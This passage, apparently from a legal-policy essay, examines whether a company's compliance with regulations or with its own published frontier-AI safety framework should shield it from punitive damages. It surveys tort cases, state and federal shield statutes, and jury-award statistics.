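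The evidence in *Silkwood* also showed that serious danger can remain when a company complies with regulations. Half a gram of plutonium could leave the plant undetected even if the company followed every regulation and all the detectors worked. A worker who left the building twice a day could therefore have carried out a pound in about 19 months. A Kerr-McGee witness said a pound of plutonium loose among the public would cause "sheer havoc and death."

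The judge did, however, tell the jury that full compliance would be very strong, perhaps conclusive, evidence against punitive damages, and that substantial compliance deserved strong consideration. An honest effort to follow the rules, the judge added, would count against finding the state of mind required for punitive damages. But Kerr-McGee's compliance was in doubt. Slightly more plutonium was missing than the rules allowed, and Kerr-McGee's own witness, a federal official, testified that the company was not keeping releases as low as it reasonably could. *Silkwood* is therefore weaker support than *Gryc* for punishing a company that followed every rule.

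### Georgia and Kentucky

Other courts begin from a presumption in the defendant's favor. In *Stone Man, Inc. v. Green* (1993), landowners near a quarry had won compensation and punitive damages for nuisance. The quarry had complied with its mining, air and water permits and, apart from one incident in 1989, with Georgia's blasting law. In 1990 it voluntarily reduced the force of its blasts. The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the punitive damages, which it considered generally inappropriate when a defendant has complied with environmental and safety rules.

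The court thought this especially true of a business with unpleasant but unavoidable side effects. That describes a quarry well, but not an AI model that helps someone build a weapon.

Georgia courts have made an exception, allowing punitive damages against a defendant that knew the government's tests would miss a serious safety problem, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Kentucky Supreme Court recognizes that compliance with safety regulations is generally inconsistent* (2015). In one case, a 17-year-old died when a General Motors pickup caught fire in a collision. The truck met federal standards, but the plaintiffs had evidence that GM knew the danger of mounting fuel tanks outside the frame. The jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. A higher court later overturned the verdict, according to Butler Prather's *Moseley v. General Motors Corp. and Ruprecht*, so the case is better authority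 for the exception than for the award.

The Kentucky Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Nissan Motor Company, Ltd v. Maddox* (2015). In 2009 a drunk driver hit Amanda and Dwayne Maddox's Nissan Pathfinder head-on. Dwayne, who weighed 170 pounds, broke a foot. Amanda, who weighed 240, needed 75 surgeries. Both seatbelts were designed to let out some webbing in a crash to protect the chest. The belt let out about two inches in a crash test with a 171-pound dummy, but Amanda's let out about nine and a half, and she slid underneath it. The jury held Nissan responsible for about $2.6 million in compensation and added $2.5 million in punitive damages.

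The court threw out the punitive damages against Nissan. Federal rules required a crash test at 30 miles per hour, and Nissan had also taken the government's voluntary test at 35, earning five stars. The court said that passing the required test weighs against punishment and that passing a harder one weighs strongly against it. Compliance with a standard, "either mandatory or voluntary," does not automatically bar punitive damages. A plaintiff can overcome compliance with evidence of very bad conduct, such as a company selling a product it knows has dangerous defects or relying on a test it knows is invalid. Absolute bars usually come from statutes (Bexis, 2015).

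The Kentucky judges found no conflict with *Gryc*, because Riegel knew that its test was invalid and Amanda Maddox had no such evidence about Nissan. The states therefore disagree mainly about cases where a company complied and the evidence about what it knew is thin or disputed. A Minnesota jury may weigh that evidence alongside everything else, while a judge in Georgia or Kentucky will often take the question of punitive damages away from the jury.

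In the second version of the convention-center attack, a judge in any of these states would let the claim for punitive damages go to the jury, because the biologists had told two senior people in a memo that the test was inadequate. In the first version, the developer did not know that its test had a gap, so it would have a good chance of avoiding punitive damages in Kentucky.

In *Nissan Motor Co. v. Maddox*, Nissan could not show that it had ever tested the belts with a heavier dummy, and it had discarded its development records under a policy of keeping them for one year after production began. The court counted this lack of evidence against the plaintiff, who had the burden of proof. One justice dissented, citing expert testimony that carmakers normally test belts for small women and large men. The majority's approach is troubling because it makes a company that never looks for a danger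 safer from punishment than one that finds it and hesitates. A framework that commits a developer to specific tests reduces this problem, but only for the risks it covers.

Evidence of some precautions won't always protect a defendant from punitive damages, even in Kentucky. In 2016 the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected a hospital's argument that the many services it had given a patient who died showed at least slight care. The court upheld punitive damages 386 times the compensatory damages (McGuireWoods, *Kentucky Supreme Court Affirms Punitive Damages 386 Times Compensatory Damages*).

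### Whether the jury hears about compliance

Evidence of compliance can help a defendant only if the judge admits it. In 2000, a Montana family's car rolled over three times, and four-month-old Tyler Malcolm died of brain injuries after his infant seat broke loose and flew out of the car. The manufacturer, Evenflo, wanted to tell the jury that the model had passed every federal test. The trial judge excluded that evidence because the federal standard covered only frontal crashes at up to 30 miles per hour, not rollovers. The jury awarded about $6.7 million in compensatory damages and $3.7 million in punitive damages.

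In *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co., Inc.* (2009), the Montana Supreme Court upheld the compensatory damages but reversed the punitive damages. The claim was for strict liability, which in Montana depends on the product's condition rather than its maker's care, so the seat's test results were irrelevant to compensation. Punitive damages depend on the maker's state of mind, and the jury had not heard the evidence of compliance, which might have explained Evenflo's conduct. The trial judge had thought that compliance showed nothing about Evenflo's attitude, since the company could not have sold the seat without it.

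Evidence of compliance might not have helped Evenflo much. Its previous model had broken apart in tests and come loose from the seatbelt. When Evenflo recalled that model, it told the regulator only about a sharp edge that might cut or pinch a child, and it kept the same open belt hooks on the new one. Two justices dissented, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Montana Supreme Court Reverses Punitive Damages Award* (2009). The dissent in *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co., Inc.* suggests that jurors might have punished Evenflo more harshly if they had heard it cite its compliance, because the regulator had warned manufacturers in 1999 that meeting the minimum was not enough.

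California may be less favorable to defendants than Montana. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2009), a business lobby, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review a California appeals court decision that, by the Chamber's account, made compliance with federal safety standards irrelevant to punitive damages. The Court declined. If other California judges followed that decision, a developer might struggle even to present its framework as a defense.

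### The dispute over deference

In 1991 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, published a study proposing a much stronger defense. As Schwartz and Silverman summarize it, a company would owe nothing in tort, not even compensation, if it met four conditions:

1. A legislature has put the risk under the authority of a specialized agency.
2. The agency has set safety controls and periodically revises them.
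3. The company complied with those controls.
4. The company told the agency everything material that it knew, or had reason to know, about the risk and how to control it.

The study also said that compliance should "at a minimum" rule out punitive damages.

Schwartz and Silverman argue for that smaller reform, limited to products and services that regulators have approved. Their main point is that agencies consult experts, collect data and weigh one danger against another, which a jury looking at a single injury can't do well. For example, enclosing a forklift would stop the operator from falling out, but federal safety officials recommend an open design so that the operator can escape in an emergency. Schwartz and Silverman also regard punitive damages as close to criminal punishment. They argue that a careful driver who obeys every traffic law and still has an accident may owe compensation,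 but hardly anyone would call him a criminal.

Dan is too easy a case, because nothing suggests that he knew of any danger. If he had noticed his brakes failing and driven on because the car had just passed its state inspection, most people would be much less forgiving, and he would be in roughly Riegel's position. The original example shows why courts should not punish drivers who are merely unlucky, which nearly every state already accepts. A better argument for the bar is that companies deserve to know in advance what courts will punish. Horvitz & Levy, a firm that filed a brief supporting the Georgia approach in *Maddox*, makes that argument.

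In *Punitive Damages and Regulated Products* (1993), Teresa Schwartz opposes even a narrow bar on punitive damages, proposed in a Senate bill covering federally approved drugs, medical devices and aircraft, with exceptions for fraud and bribery. Schwartz concedes that the proposal was "not draconian" but objects that it would weaken the incentive for safety in some of the riskiest products on the market. Schwartz argues that agencies are not reliable enough to make up the difference, citing deregulation under Presidents Reagan and Bush, and denies that juries were awarding punitive damages routinely or without good grounds.

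Ausness takes a position between the two, arguing that compliance should defeat most claims because agencies generally regulate product safety well and more cheaply than courts. But Ausness would allow injured people to show that a standard was obsolete or inadequate. That exception would have let Lee Ann Gryc's lawyers present their evidence about the newspaper.

### A standard the developer wrote

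Schwartz and Silverman, Teresa Schwartz, and Ausness are all writing about standards set by a public agency. A frontier framework clearly meets only the third of the 1991 study's four conditions, and only if the developer complied with it.

It fails the first two because no agency sets or revises the limits under the state laws. Developers revise their own frameworks, but they are the ones the controls are supposed to restrain.

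California's and New York's bans on misleading statements partly meet the fourth condition, but they are narrower than a duty to disclose all material information. By contrast, a company seeking approval for a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration all known information about it, and experts then decide whether the drug is safe and effective.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later American Law Institute summary of the law, suggests a test that frameworks come closer to passing. According to Schwartz and Silverman, it would let a court treat a product as safe when it complies with a standard that is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a full, fair and thorough process that drew on real expertise. Many frameworks are recent, and one with a detailed biological test may address the exact danger that caused the harm.

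Supporters of a shield can correctly argue that the leading developers know more about their models than any agency does. But Riegel also knew more about flannelette than the government did, and the court counted that knowledge against the company. Courts defer to agencies not only for their expertise but also because an agency does not profit from accepting more risk. A developer earns the revenue from an early release, while other people bear much of the danger.

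Of the standards in these cases, the test in *Gryc* is the most like a developer's framework, because the industry wrote it. But Congress then adopted that test, and no legislature has adopted a developer's thresholds.

A developer would prefer to cite *Maddox*, where the court gave Nissan credit for a voluntary test. But the government designed that test, and Nissan had no say in what earned five stars. A developer would deserve similar credit if its model had passed a demanding test that someone else designed and graded. It would deserve less credit for passing its own test, depending on how hard that test was.

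### Frameworks as industry custom

A published safety framework resembles industry custom, the precautions that companies in the same business usually take. Courts admit custom as evidence of reasonable care but do not treat it as conclusive. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. Working radios would have brought warnings of the weather, but most tug owners did not yet supply radios. The federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

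One company's framework is weaker evidence than a practice most developers share, because it shows only what that company chose to do. All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards on deployment, so a developer without any would look careless. A developer that hasn't committed to demanding tests could point out that five of the twelve frameworks also lack that commitment. A plaintiff could respond by citing *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that following common industry practice can still be negligent.

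Industry custom should matter more in deciding whether to punish a company than in deciding whether it was negligent, because a company that does what its competitors do may honestly believe that this is safe, even if the whole industry is wrong. The majority in *Maddox* also refused to treat other carmakers' safer designs as proof that Nissan was reckless. But following custom did not protect Riegel. In 1967 no mill was selling flame-retardant flannelette in any volume, and Riegel's experts testified that a warning label would have made its cloth unsellable next to identical cloth from competitors. The jury awarded punitive damages because Riegel knew how fast its cloth burned and the families buying the pajamas did not.

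## Statutes that trade punitive damages for compliance

Under the common law, a court decides after the injury how much weight to give a company's compliance, based on the evidence. Some legislatures have instead barred punitive damages in advance against companies that met a stated standard, though these companies can still be made to pay compensation. Of these laws, the ones on data breaches are most like a shield for AI developers because they protect a business that follows a safety program it wrote itself.

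### Data breaches in Connecticut and Texas

Connecticut's Public Act 21-119, which took effect on October 1, 2021, limits punitive damages in tort suits claiming that a business's lack of reasonable cybersecurity controls resulted in a data breach. Under the text in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 747*, a court may not award punitive damages if the business "created, maintained and complied with" a written cybersecurity program that conforms to a recognized framework. The protection covers businesses of any size that handle personal information.

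The statute lists six general frameworks. Three come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and a fourth is the federal framework that the government uses to vet cloud services. The fifth comes from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and the sixth from two international standards bodies. A hospital or bank already subject to federal security rules can conform to those instead. A business that relies on the payment-card industry's standard must also conform to one of the six. When a framework changes, the business has six months to conform to the new version.

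The required scope of the program depends on the size of the business, what it does, how sensitive its data are, and what security tools cost. The statute does not specify who has to prove compliance, and the law firm Hogan Lovells thought it unclear what evidence courts would want.

Connecticut's shield does not apply if the lack of reasonable controls resulted from gross negligence or from willful or wanton conduct. This exception removes most of the shield's protection, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct at least as bad as gross negligence. A jury that finds such conduct has usually also found facts that trigger the exception. The shield gives little help to a business that fears a jury will wrongly find it reckless, because the same mistake would remove the shield.

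Texas's Senate Bill 2610, in force since September 1, 2025, protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees that own or license computerized sensitive personal data, according to the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 542. Cybersecurity Program* (2025). The business must prove that it had a conforming program in place at the time of the breach. Texas accepts all six of Connecticut's general frameworks, three more by name, and "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry," so courts will have to decide what counts as similar. When a framework is revised, a business has at least a year to adopt the new version.

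The requirements increase with the size of the business. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 needs moderate measures, including a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security. One with 100 to 249 must conform to a full framework. However, another clause requires every business's program to conform to a recognized framework. Read literally, that clause would make the lighter requirements pointless, so courts will probably not read it that way.

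The Texas statute contains no exception for gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud. Suppose a clinic with 60 employees follows an accepted framework, and its technician warns the owner that a new kind of attack could bypass the framework's controls. The owner ignores the warning, and thieves take the patients' records. The clinic would lose its protection in Connecticut if a jury found willful or wanton conduct, but would probably keep it in Texas. The patients' best argument there would be that the program was no longer designed, as the statute requires, to protect against "any threat or hazard" to the data.

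The sponsor's reason for the Texas law does not apply to frontier developers. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor argues that small firms often lack the lawyers or insurance to defend against costly claims. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can afford both.

Hogan Lovells notes that Ohio (since 2018) and Utah (since 2021) go further and give businesses with qualifying programs a defense to the claim itself, which is closer to full immunity than to a punitive-damages shield.

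Under the Connecticut and Texas laws, a court can compare the company's program with a document that someone else wrote. The state laws on frontier AI provide no such document.

### Products the government regulates

Older statutes shield manufacturers from punitive damages when their products satisfied a regulator. Under section 300aa-23 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, part of a 1986 law on vaccine injuries, a suit against a vaccine manufacturer has three stages. The court decides whether the manufacturer is liable, then how much compensation it owes, and then whether it owes punitive damages. The manufacturer avoids punitive damages if it shows that it complied, in all material respects, with the federal requirements that apply to the vaccine and relate to the injury.

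A vaccine manufacturer loses its protection from punitive damages if it committed fraud or intentionally and wrongfully withheld information from the government during the approval process. It also loses that protection if it wrongfully withheld information about safety or effectiveness after approval, or engaged in other illegal activity concerning the safety and effectiveness of vaccines. In every case, the misconduct must be related to the injury.

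Under the same law, compliance gives a manufacturer less protection against having to pay compensation. Its warnings are presumed adequate, but the injured person can overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the manufacturer failed to take due care anyway. A manufacturer that broke no law and told the government everything cannot owe punitive damages, however careless it was.

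The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Punitive damages under food and drug product liability, limitation* (2022) bars punitive damages over a drug, device, food or food additive that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and got it. It also protects products that are generally recognized as safe and effective under the agency's rules. The protection does not apply if the manufacturer "knowingly withheld or misrepresented" information it had to give the agency and that information was material and relevant to the harm.

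New Jersey courts read the word "approved" strictly. Many medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a quicker route in which the manufacturer shows only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports a ruling that this clearance is not approval and does not bar punitive damages. A court that reasoned this way would probably give little weight to an AI framework, which no official has to approve.

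Ohio protects drugs and devices in much the same way, and extends similar protection to most other products. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Punitive or exemplary damages from manufacturer or supplier*, the manufacturer of any other product owes no punitive damages if it fully complied with all applicable government safety and performance standards and a government standard covers the alleged defect. The manufacturer loses this protection if the injured person proves that it fraudulently withheld relevant information from the agency, or misrepresented it, in violation of those standards. The injured person need only show that this is more likely than not, although punitive damages otherwise require clear and convincing evidence of "flagrant disregard" for safety.

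The Ohio law would probably have changed the result in *Gryc*, the flammable pajamas case, because Riegel's fabric had passed the federal test. The family would have had to prove that Riegel broke the rules by deceiving the government, even if they could show that it knew the test was worthless. Ohio's legislature did not adopt the exception that Georgia and Kentucky judges make for such knowledge.

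Arizona has the widest of these laws, the Arizona Legislature's *12-689. Exemption from punitive or exemplary damages; applicability; definitions*. It protects manufacturers, sellers and service providers, and any one of three grounds is enough:

1. A government agency approved, cleared or licensed the product, and the product matched the terms of that decision.
2. The product, activity or service complied with all the state and federal laws and rules relevant to the risk that allegedly caused the harm.
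3. The claim is about contract terms, statements or practices that an agency's rules authorized, or that complied with them.

A company loses the protection by bribing an official to get or keep an approval, or by selling the product after a final order withdrawing it. Deceiving an agency or failing to report a risk also removes the protection, but only if the agency itself has taken final action finding a violation. For failure to report, the agency must have found that the company knowingly broke its reporting rules.

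The American Tort Reform Association's *Manufacturer Exemption from Punitive Damages* defends the Arizona law, enacted in 2012, by arguing that punitive damages exist to punish and deter unlawful conduct, so a company that obeyed the law doesn't deserve them. But punitive damages also punish conduct that no specific rule forbids. The landlord who painted over the rusty railing would deserve punishment even if the building code did not mention railings.

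No Arizona or federal statute requires a safety framework, so a frontier developer could try to use the Arizona law today by arguing that it complied with every relevant law because there were none. Courts may well reject that argument. Among services, the statute protects only those that a government agency regulates, approves or licenses, and it defines a product as an "object", a word that fits software poorly. Compliance with California's law would not help, because only Arizona and federal law count.

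But if Congress required developers to follow their own frameworks and had an agency oversee them, a developer that complied would have a much better argument. Arizona would then have something close to a punitive-damages shield for AI, even though its legislature had never debated one.

Arizona also gives more limited protection to companies that look for dangers. Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Reasonable remedial measures; cause of action; punitive damages* (2005), if a company reviews a product's safety and then takes reasonable steps to fix what it finds, the plaintiff in a product-liability suit may not use the review to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The plaintiff may still use it for other purposes, such as contradicting the company's testimony. This rule addresses the worry in *Kolstad* that learning about a risk creates evidence of guilt, but it does not protect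 a company that finds a danger and does nothing about it.

### Terrorism and nuclear accidents

Two federal laws restrict punitive damages after catastrophes. Neither bar depends on whether the defendant followed safety rules at the time.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 encourages companies to sell technology for preventing or responding to terrorism. Section 442 of title 6 of the U.S. Code bars punitive damages if the Secretary of Homeland Security has designated the technology as qualified, someone has deployed it against an attack that the Secretary determines was terrorism, and the claim arises from that attack and could cause the seller a loss. The bar has no exception for fraud or recklessness. The seller must carry liability insurance in an amount the Secretary certifies, and its total liability, including compensation, cannot exceed the limits of that insurance. Victims could therefore go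 partly unpaid, which makes the act more generous to companies than a punitive-damages shield alone.

A second level of protection requires more from the seller. The department reviews the technology's design and checks that it will work as intended, is safe for that use and "conforms to the Seller's specifications." A seller that passes is presumed to qualify for the government contractor defense, which can defeat a claim altogether. Only fraud or willful misconduct in the information submitted to the department can overcome the presumption. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, a law firm alert (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026), calls the two levels designation and certification.

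Certification is an interesting precedent for AI frameworks because the government checks a product partly against specifications that the company wrote, though it also decides for itself whether the product is safe. The act would rarely cover a frontier model, because it applies only to technology designed, modified or bought for the specific purpose of dealing with terrorism. A filter built to catch people planning attacks might qualify, but the general-purpose model behind it would not.

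The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and to waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Act bars punitive damages only against a defendant for whom the United States must pay under an indemnity agreement covering the accident (42 U.S.C. § 2210(s)). Congress added this bar in 1988, for accidents on or after August 20 of that year.

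A federal appeals court explained in *In re TMI* (1995) how narrow the bar on punitive damages is. More than 2,000 people had sued over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, alleging that the defendants knew about faulty equipment and had falsified leak tests. The court let them seek punitive damages because the accident happened before 1988 and Congress had chosen not to bar such awards in all nuclear cases. It quoted a Senate explanation that the bar would keep taxpayers from paying punitive damages.

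Under the Price-Anderson Act, according to 2002 testimony to the U.S. Senate, a reactor licensee might owe punitive damages for reckless misconduct, but nothing evidently limited the government's indemnity for a contractor working for the Department of Energy. The Act is a precedent for shielding AI developers only if the government will be paying the victims, and no state framework law provides for that.

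### How the fraud exception can fail

Most of the product statutes remove protection from a company that deceived its regulator. Without this exception, a company could get approval by lying and then use the approval to avoid punitive damages for what it hid. But a state's exception may not work when the regulator is federal.

In 1984 and again in 1985, the FDA refused to clear a bone-screw device that AcroMed had made for spinal surgery. In December 1985 AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, split the device into parts, renamed them and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them two months later. Patients sued, saying that screws in their spines had injured them and would never have reached the market if the companies had been honest about the intended use.

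The patients lost in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), where seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law prevents people from suing under state law for fraud on the FDA. The agency has its own powers to investigate and punish deception, and it decides how aggressively to use them. The Court reasoned that if juries in fifty states could second-guess what a company told the agency, some companies would avoid applying and others would protect themselves by sending the agency far more documents than it needed.

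Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result because the FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left the screws on the market. But Stevens objected that under the majority's reasoning, an injured person would have no remedy even if the FDA had found fraud and withdrawn the product.

After *Buckman*, which did not involve a shield, other courts had to decide whether its reasoning also stopped plaintiffs from proving fraud to get past one. Julia Garcia needed a liver transplant after taking Duract, a painkiller that the FDA had approved. Michigan law at the time gave makers of approved drugs full immunity unless they had deceived or bribed the agency. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff could use those exceptions only if the federal government itself had found fraud or bribery, which it had not done in Garcia's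 case.

The plaintiff argued that if the exceptions failed, the immunity should fail too. The court disagreed, because it thought Michigan's legislature would have preferred immunity with weakened exceptions to no immunity at all, and that federal authorities could still prosecute companies that lied. It later applied this rule to a company accused of failing to submit required information to the FDA, in an opinion published by FindLaw.

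In New Jersey, a plaintiff proved the exception but still lost the punitive award. John McDarby had a heart attack after four years on Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In April 2006 an Atlantic City jury found clear and convincing evidence that Merck had withheld material information about the drug from the FDA, according to *Vioxx Jury in N.J. Orders $9 Mil. in Punitive Damages* (Brennan, 2006). The jury had already awarded McDarby and his wife $4.5 million in compensation, and it added $9 million in punitive damages. In 2008 a state appeals court upheld McDarby's compensation but reversed the punitive award, ruling that *Buckman* applied because the punitive claim depended on what Merck should have told a federal agency.

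Courts applying New Jersey law have generally followed that decision, according to Sullivan (2012), writing on a blog for defense lawyers. A federal judge in Florida did so in 2018 in a case about a Novartis cancer drug (Hollingsworth LLP's *Federal Court Holds N.J. Statute Precludes Punitive Damages* (2018)). In these cases the bar on punitive damages still applies, and plaintiffs cannot use the exception meant to limit it, except perhaps when the FDA itself has found fraud.

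In 2006 a different federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Calabresi, disagreed and let the plaintiffs use the Michigan law's fraud exception. The judges confined *Buckman* to suits in which deceiving the agency is the whole claim. Garcia's injury came from an allegedly dangerous drug, and fraud mattered only because the company raised its immunity. This seems the better reading, since *Buckman* itself distinguished claims that exist only because of federal disclosure rules from claims that rest on traditional tort law. The Supreme Court took up the 2006 decision but divided equally in 2008, which left the decision in place without settling the question for other courts.

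A shield for AI developers could avoid the problem if Congress wrote its own fraud exception, as it did for vaccines, because a federal exception cannot conflict with federal law in the way a state's can. A state could instead base its exception on false statements to the public or to a state agency, since *Buckman* concerned a company's dealings with a federal agency. California's ban on materially misleading statements about a framework could be the basis for such an exception. The problem could return if a developer met its state duties through a designated federal standard and misled the federal agency in charge of that standard.

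Arizona's solution would work badly for AI. Its law avoids conflict with *Buckman* by requiring the agency to make the finding of deception, so victims depend on an agency having the time and will to act. No agency approves AI frameworks, so an exception worded like Arizona's might never apply, even if a developer's own emails showed that it had invented its test results.

### Evidence that shields change behavior

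Supporters predicted that the cybersecurity laws would make data safer. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont (2021) presented Connecticut's law as a way to both help business and improve the security of consumers' data. The sponsor of the Texas law expected it to encourage investment in recognized frameworks. Both statements describe the laws' aims without measuring what businesses did.

That would be hard to measure because businesses also improve their security in response to new attacks, insurers' demands and federal rules. An improvement in Connecticut after 2021 would therefore prove little without a comparison to similar businesses elsewhere. Any effect in Connecticut might also be small, since the exception leaves so little protection. The Texas law should have a stronger effect, but it is only fifteen months old and applies only to claims that arose after it took effect.

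The drug laws are older but no easier to study. In 2007, Bexis listed laws in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon and Utah that barred punitive damages for drugs that met FDA requirements. But manufacturers sell the same drug nationwide, so a shield in one state removes only part of the threat of punitive damages and gives them little reason to change their testing. The same would be true of a state shield for AI, because developers usually release one model across the country. Counting lawsuits would not show whether a shield had made companies safer, because suits might also fall if lawyers saw less money in them.

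### The shields compared with an AI framework

The table compares the existing laws with a shield that a legislature might attach to the frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who verifies compliance | What removes protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, data breaches | Federal agencies and outside standards bodies; the business writes a program to match | A court, after the breach | Gross negligence, or willful or wanton conduct |
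| Texas, data breaches | The same kinds of bodies, with lighter rules for businesses under 100 employees | A court, after the breach | No listed exception |
| Federal vaccine act | Congress and the FDA | The FDA before sale, then a court | Deceiving the government, or related illegal activity |
| New Jersey, drugs and devices | The FDA | The FDA, before sale | Deceiving the FDA, though many courts won't let a jury decide that |
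| Ohio, all products | The FDA or another government body | The FDA for most drugs and devices; a court for other products | Deceiving the agency |
| Arizona section 12-689 | State and federal government | An agency or a court | An agency's finding of deception or unreported risks; bribery; sale after a withdrawal order |
| SAFETY Act | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | The department | Nothing, once the bar applies |
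| Price-Anderson Act | No safety standard; the bar depends on federal indemnity | Not applicable | The bar covers only defendants for whom the government must pay |
| Shield based on an AI framework | The developer | The developer; also an outside auditor in Illinois from 2028; a court, after the harm | Whatever the legislature chooses |

In every existing law that grants protection for compliance, someone other than the defendant writes the standard. Where an agency reviews the product before sale, the exceptions mostly cover companies that deceive the agency. Connecticut's law involves no such review, and it withholds protection for bad conduct of any kind. AI frameworks are closer to Connecticut's situation, so an exception limited to fraud would leave much other misconduct protected.

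In the second version of the convention-center attack, the developer released the model despite the biologists' memo, but it had followed its framework and lied to nobody. A shield like Ohio's, extended to self-written frameworks, would save it the $1.5 billion in punitive damages, and so would one like the Texas law. Under a shield like Connecticut's, the jury could still award those damages if it found the developer had acted wantonly.

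## How often juries award punitive damages, and how much survives review

Studies of real trials give some support to the claim that juries punish companies in unpredictable amounts, but much less to the claim that they do so too readily. Supporters of a shield often make both claims. If both were true, a developer that followed its framework would need protection from bad luck.

### Trials in state courts

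*Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011) reports a survey by the U.S. Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics. The survey covered trials in 156 counties, representing about 25,000 tort and contract trials nationwide. Plaintiffs received punitive damages in 700 of the 14,359 trials they won, or 5%. The median punitive award was $64,000, and 13% were $1 million or more. In 76% of trials with both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was no more than three times the compensatory award. The survey is now 21 years old.

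The rate depended heavily on the type of case. Plaintiffs who won at trial received punitive damages in nearly a third of intentional-tort cases, such as assault, but in 1% or less of car accident or medical malpractice cases. The rate for product liability was also 1% in tables from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2011), based on only 95 trials.

Punitive awards were just as unusual against makers of regulated products. Schwartz, who opposed barring punitive damages for federally approved drugs, devices and aircraft, relied on counts by the law professor Michael Rustad. Rustad found 355 punitive awards in product-liability cases nationwide between 1965 and 1990. Plaintiffs filed 161,686 such cases in the federal courts alone between 1974 and 1990. Medical products accounted for 53 of the awards, about two a year, and probably a fifth of those 53 concerned one contraceptive, the Dalkon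 Shield. More than half of the 355 awards were later reversed or reduced, mostly through appeals and settlements. Schwartz gives no matching count for aircraft. But the Senate committee that supported the bar named only one award it thought wrong in any of the three industries, an $8 million vaccine award that the Kansas Supreme Court had already reversed.

These low rates can understate the chance of punitive damages after a catastrophe, because most plaintiffs who win never asked for them. *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues, 2010) used the 2005 survey to look only at plaintiffs who had asked for punitive damages and won at trial. About 30% received them, and the rate rose with the harm, from 21% when compensation was below $10,000 to 53% when it was between $1 million and $10 million, and 82% when it was $10 million or more.

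The last group contained only 11 trials. Lawyers also choose when to seek punitive damages, so a disaster with no sign of misconduct would not carry an 82% risk. Still, the victims of an AI catastrophe would probably seek punitive damages over an enormous loss. If they won on liability, a punitive award would be a serious possibility.

Only about 3% of the civil cases in the survey's counties ended in a trial, and the survey has no information on settlements. Schwartz reports that plaintiffs' lawyers generally told Rustad that defendants never pay punitive damages as such in a settlement, but that the threat of punitive damages raises what defendants pay for the actual loss. By removing that threat, a shield could reduce what victims collect when they settle.

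### Juries, judges and prediction

*Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) compared juries with judges who decided cases alone, using 11,610 trials that plaintiffs won in large counties in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Juries awarded punitive damages in about 5% of the trials they decided, and judges in about 4%. Sixty percent of the awards were below $100,000.

The median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62 for juries and 0.66 for judges, so the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensatory award. The mean ratio was much higher, 2.90 for juries and 1.60 for judges, because a few extreme awards raised it. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 13.81 for juries and 4.54 for judges.

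When plaintiffs won cases involving physical injury, judges awarded punitive damages more often than juries did (6.1% of cases against 2.2%). When plaintiffs won cases without physical injury, juries awarded them more often (11.6% against 3.5%). But judges and juries hear different cases, and the study could not show how either would have decided the other's cases.

The economists Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi concluded that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded more, as McMichael and Viscusi (2022) recount in *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages*. Eisenberg and colleagues replied that the difference in likelihood was not statistically significant in the one analysis that allowed for how the sample was drawn. On these figures, a developer would have little reason to prefer a judge after a poisoning, though it might after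 a cyberattack that caused only financial losses.

Researchers can predict the size of a punitive award better than whether a plaintiff will get one. McMichael and Viscusi describe a 1997 study, also led by Theodore Eisenberg, in which compensation explained about 47% of the variation in the size of awards. The study explained only 12% of the variation in whether there was an award. The 47% is also less reassuring than it sounds because it refers to the logarithm of the award, a scale on which the gap between $10,000 and $100,000 is as large as the gap between $100 million and $1 billion.

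Knowing whether the plaintiff asked for punitive damages helps a little in predicting an award. The models that Eisenberg and colleagues built in 2010 correctly classified whether a request would succeed about 70% or more of the time. But about 65% of the requests in the unweighted sample failed, so predicting failure every time would have been nearly as accurate.

This is the best evidence for a shield in the trial data, since a shield would settle in advance the question that is hardest to predict. But it is weaker than it looks, because the models use facts such as the type of case, the place and the size of the loss, and include nothing about what the defendant knew. A lawyer who has read the company's emails should be able to predict the answer much better.

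### Awards over $100 million

Developers have more reason to fear extreme awards. McMichael and Viscusi found 167 punitive awards of at least $100 million between 1981 and 2020, about four a year. Of these, 89 came after the Supreme Court decided *State Farm* in 2003.

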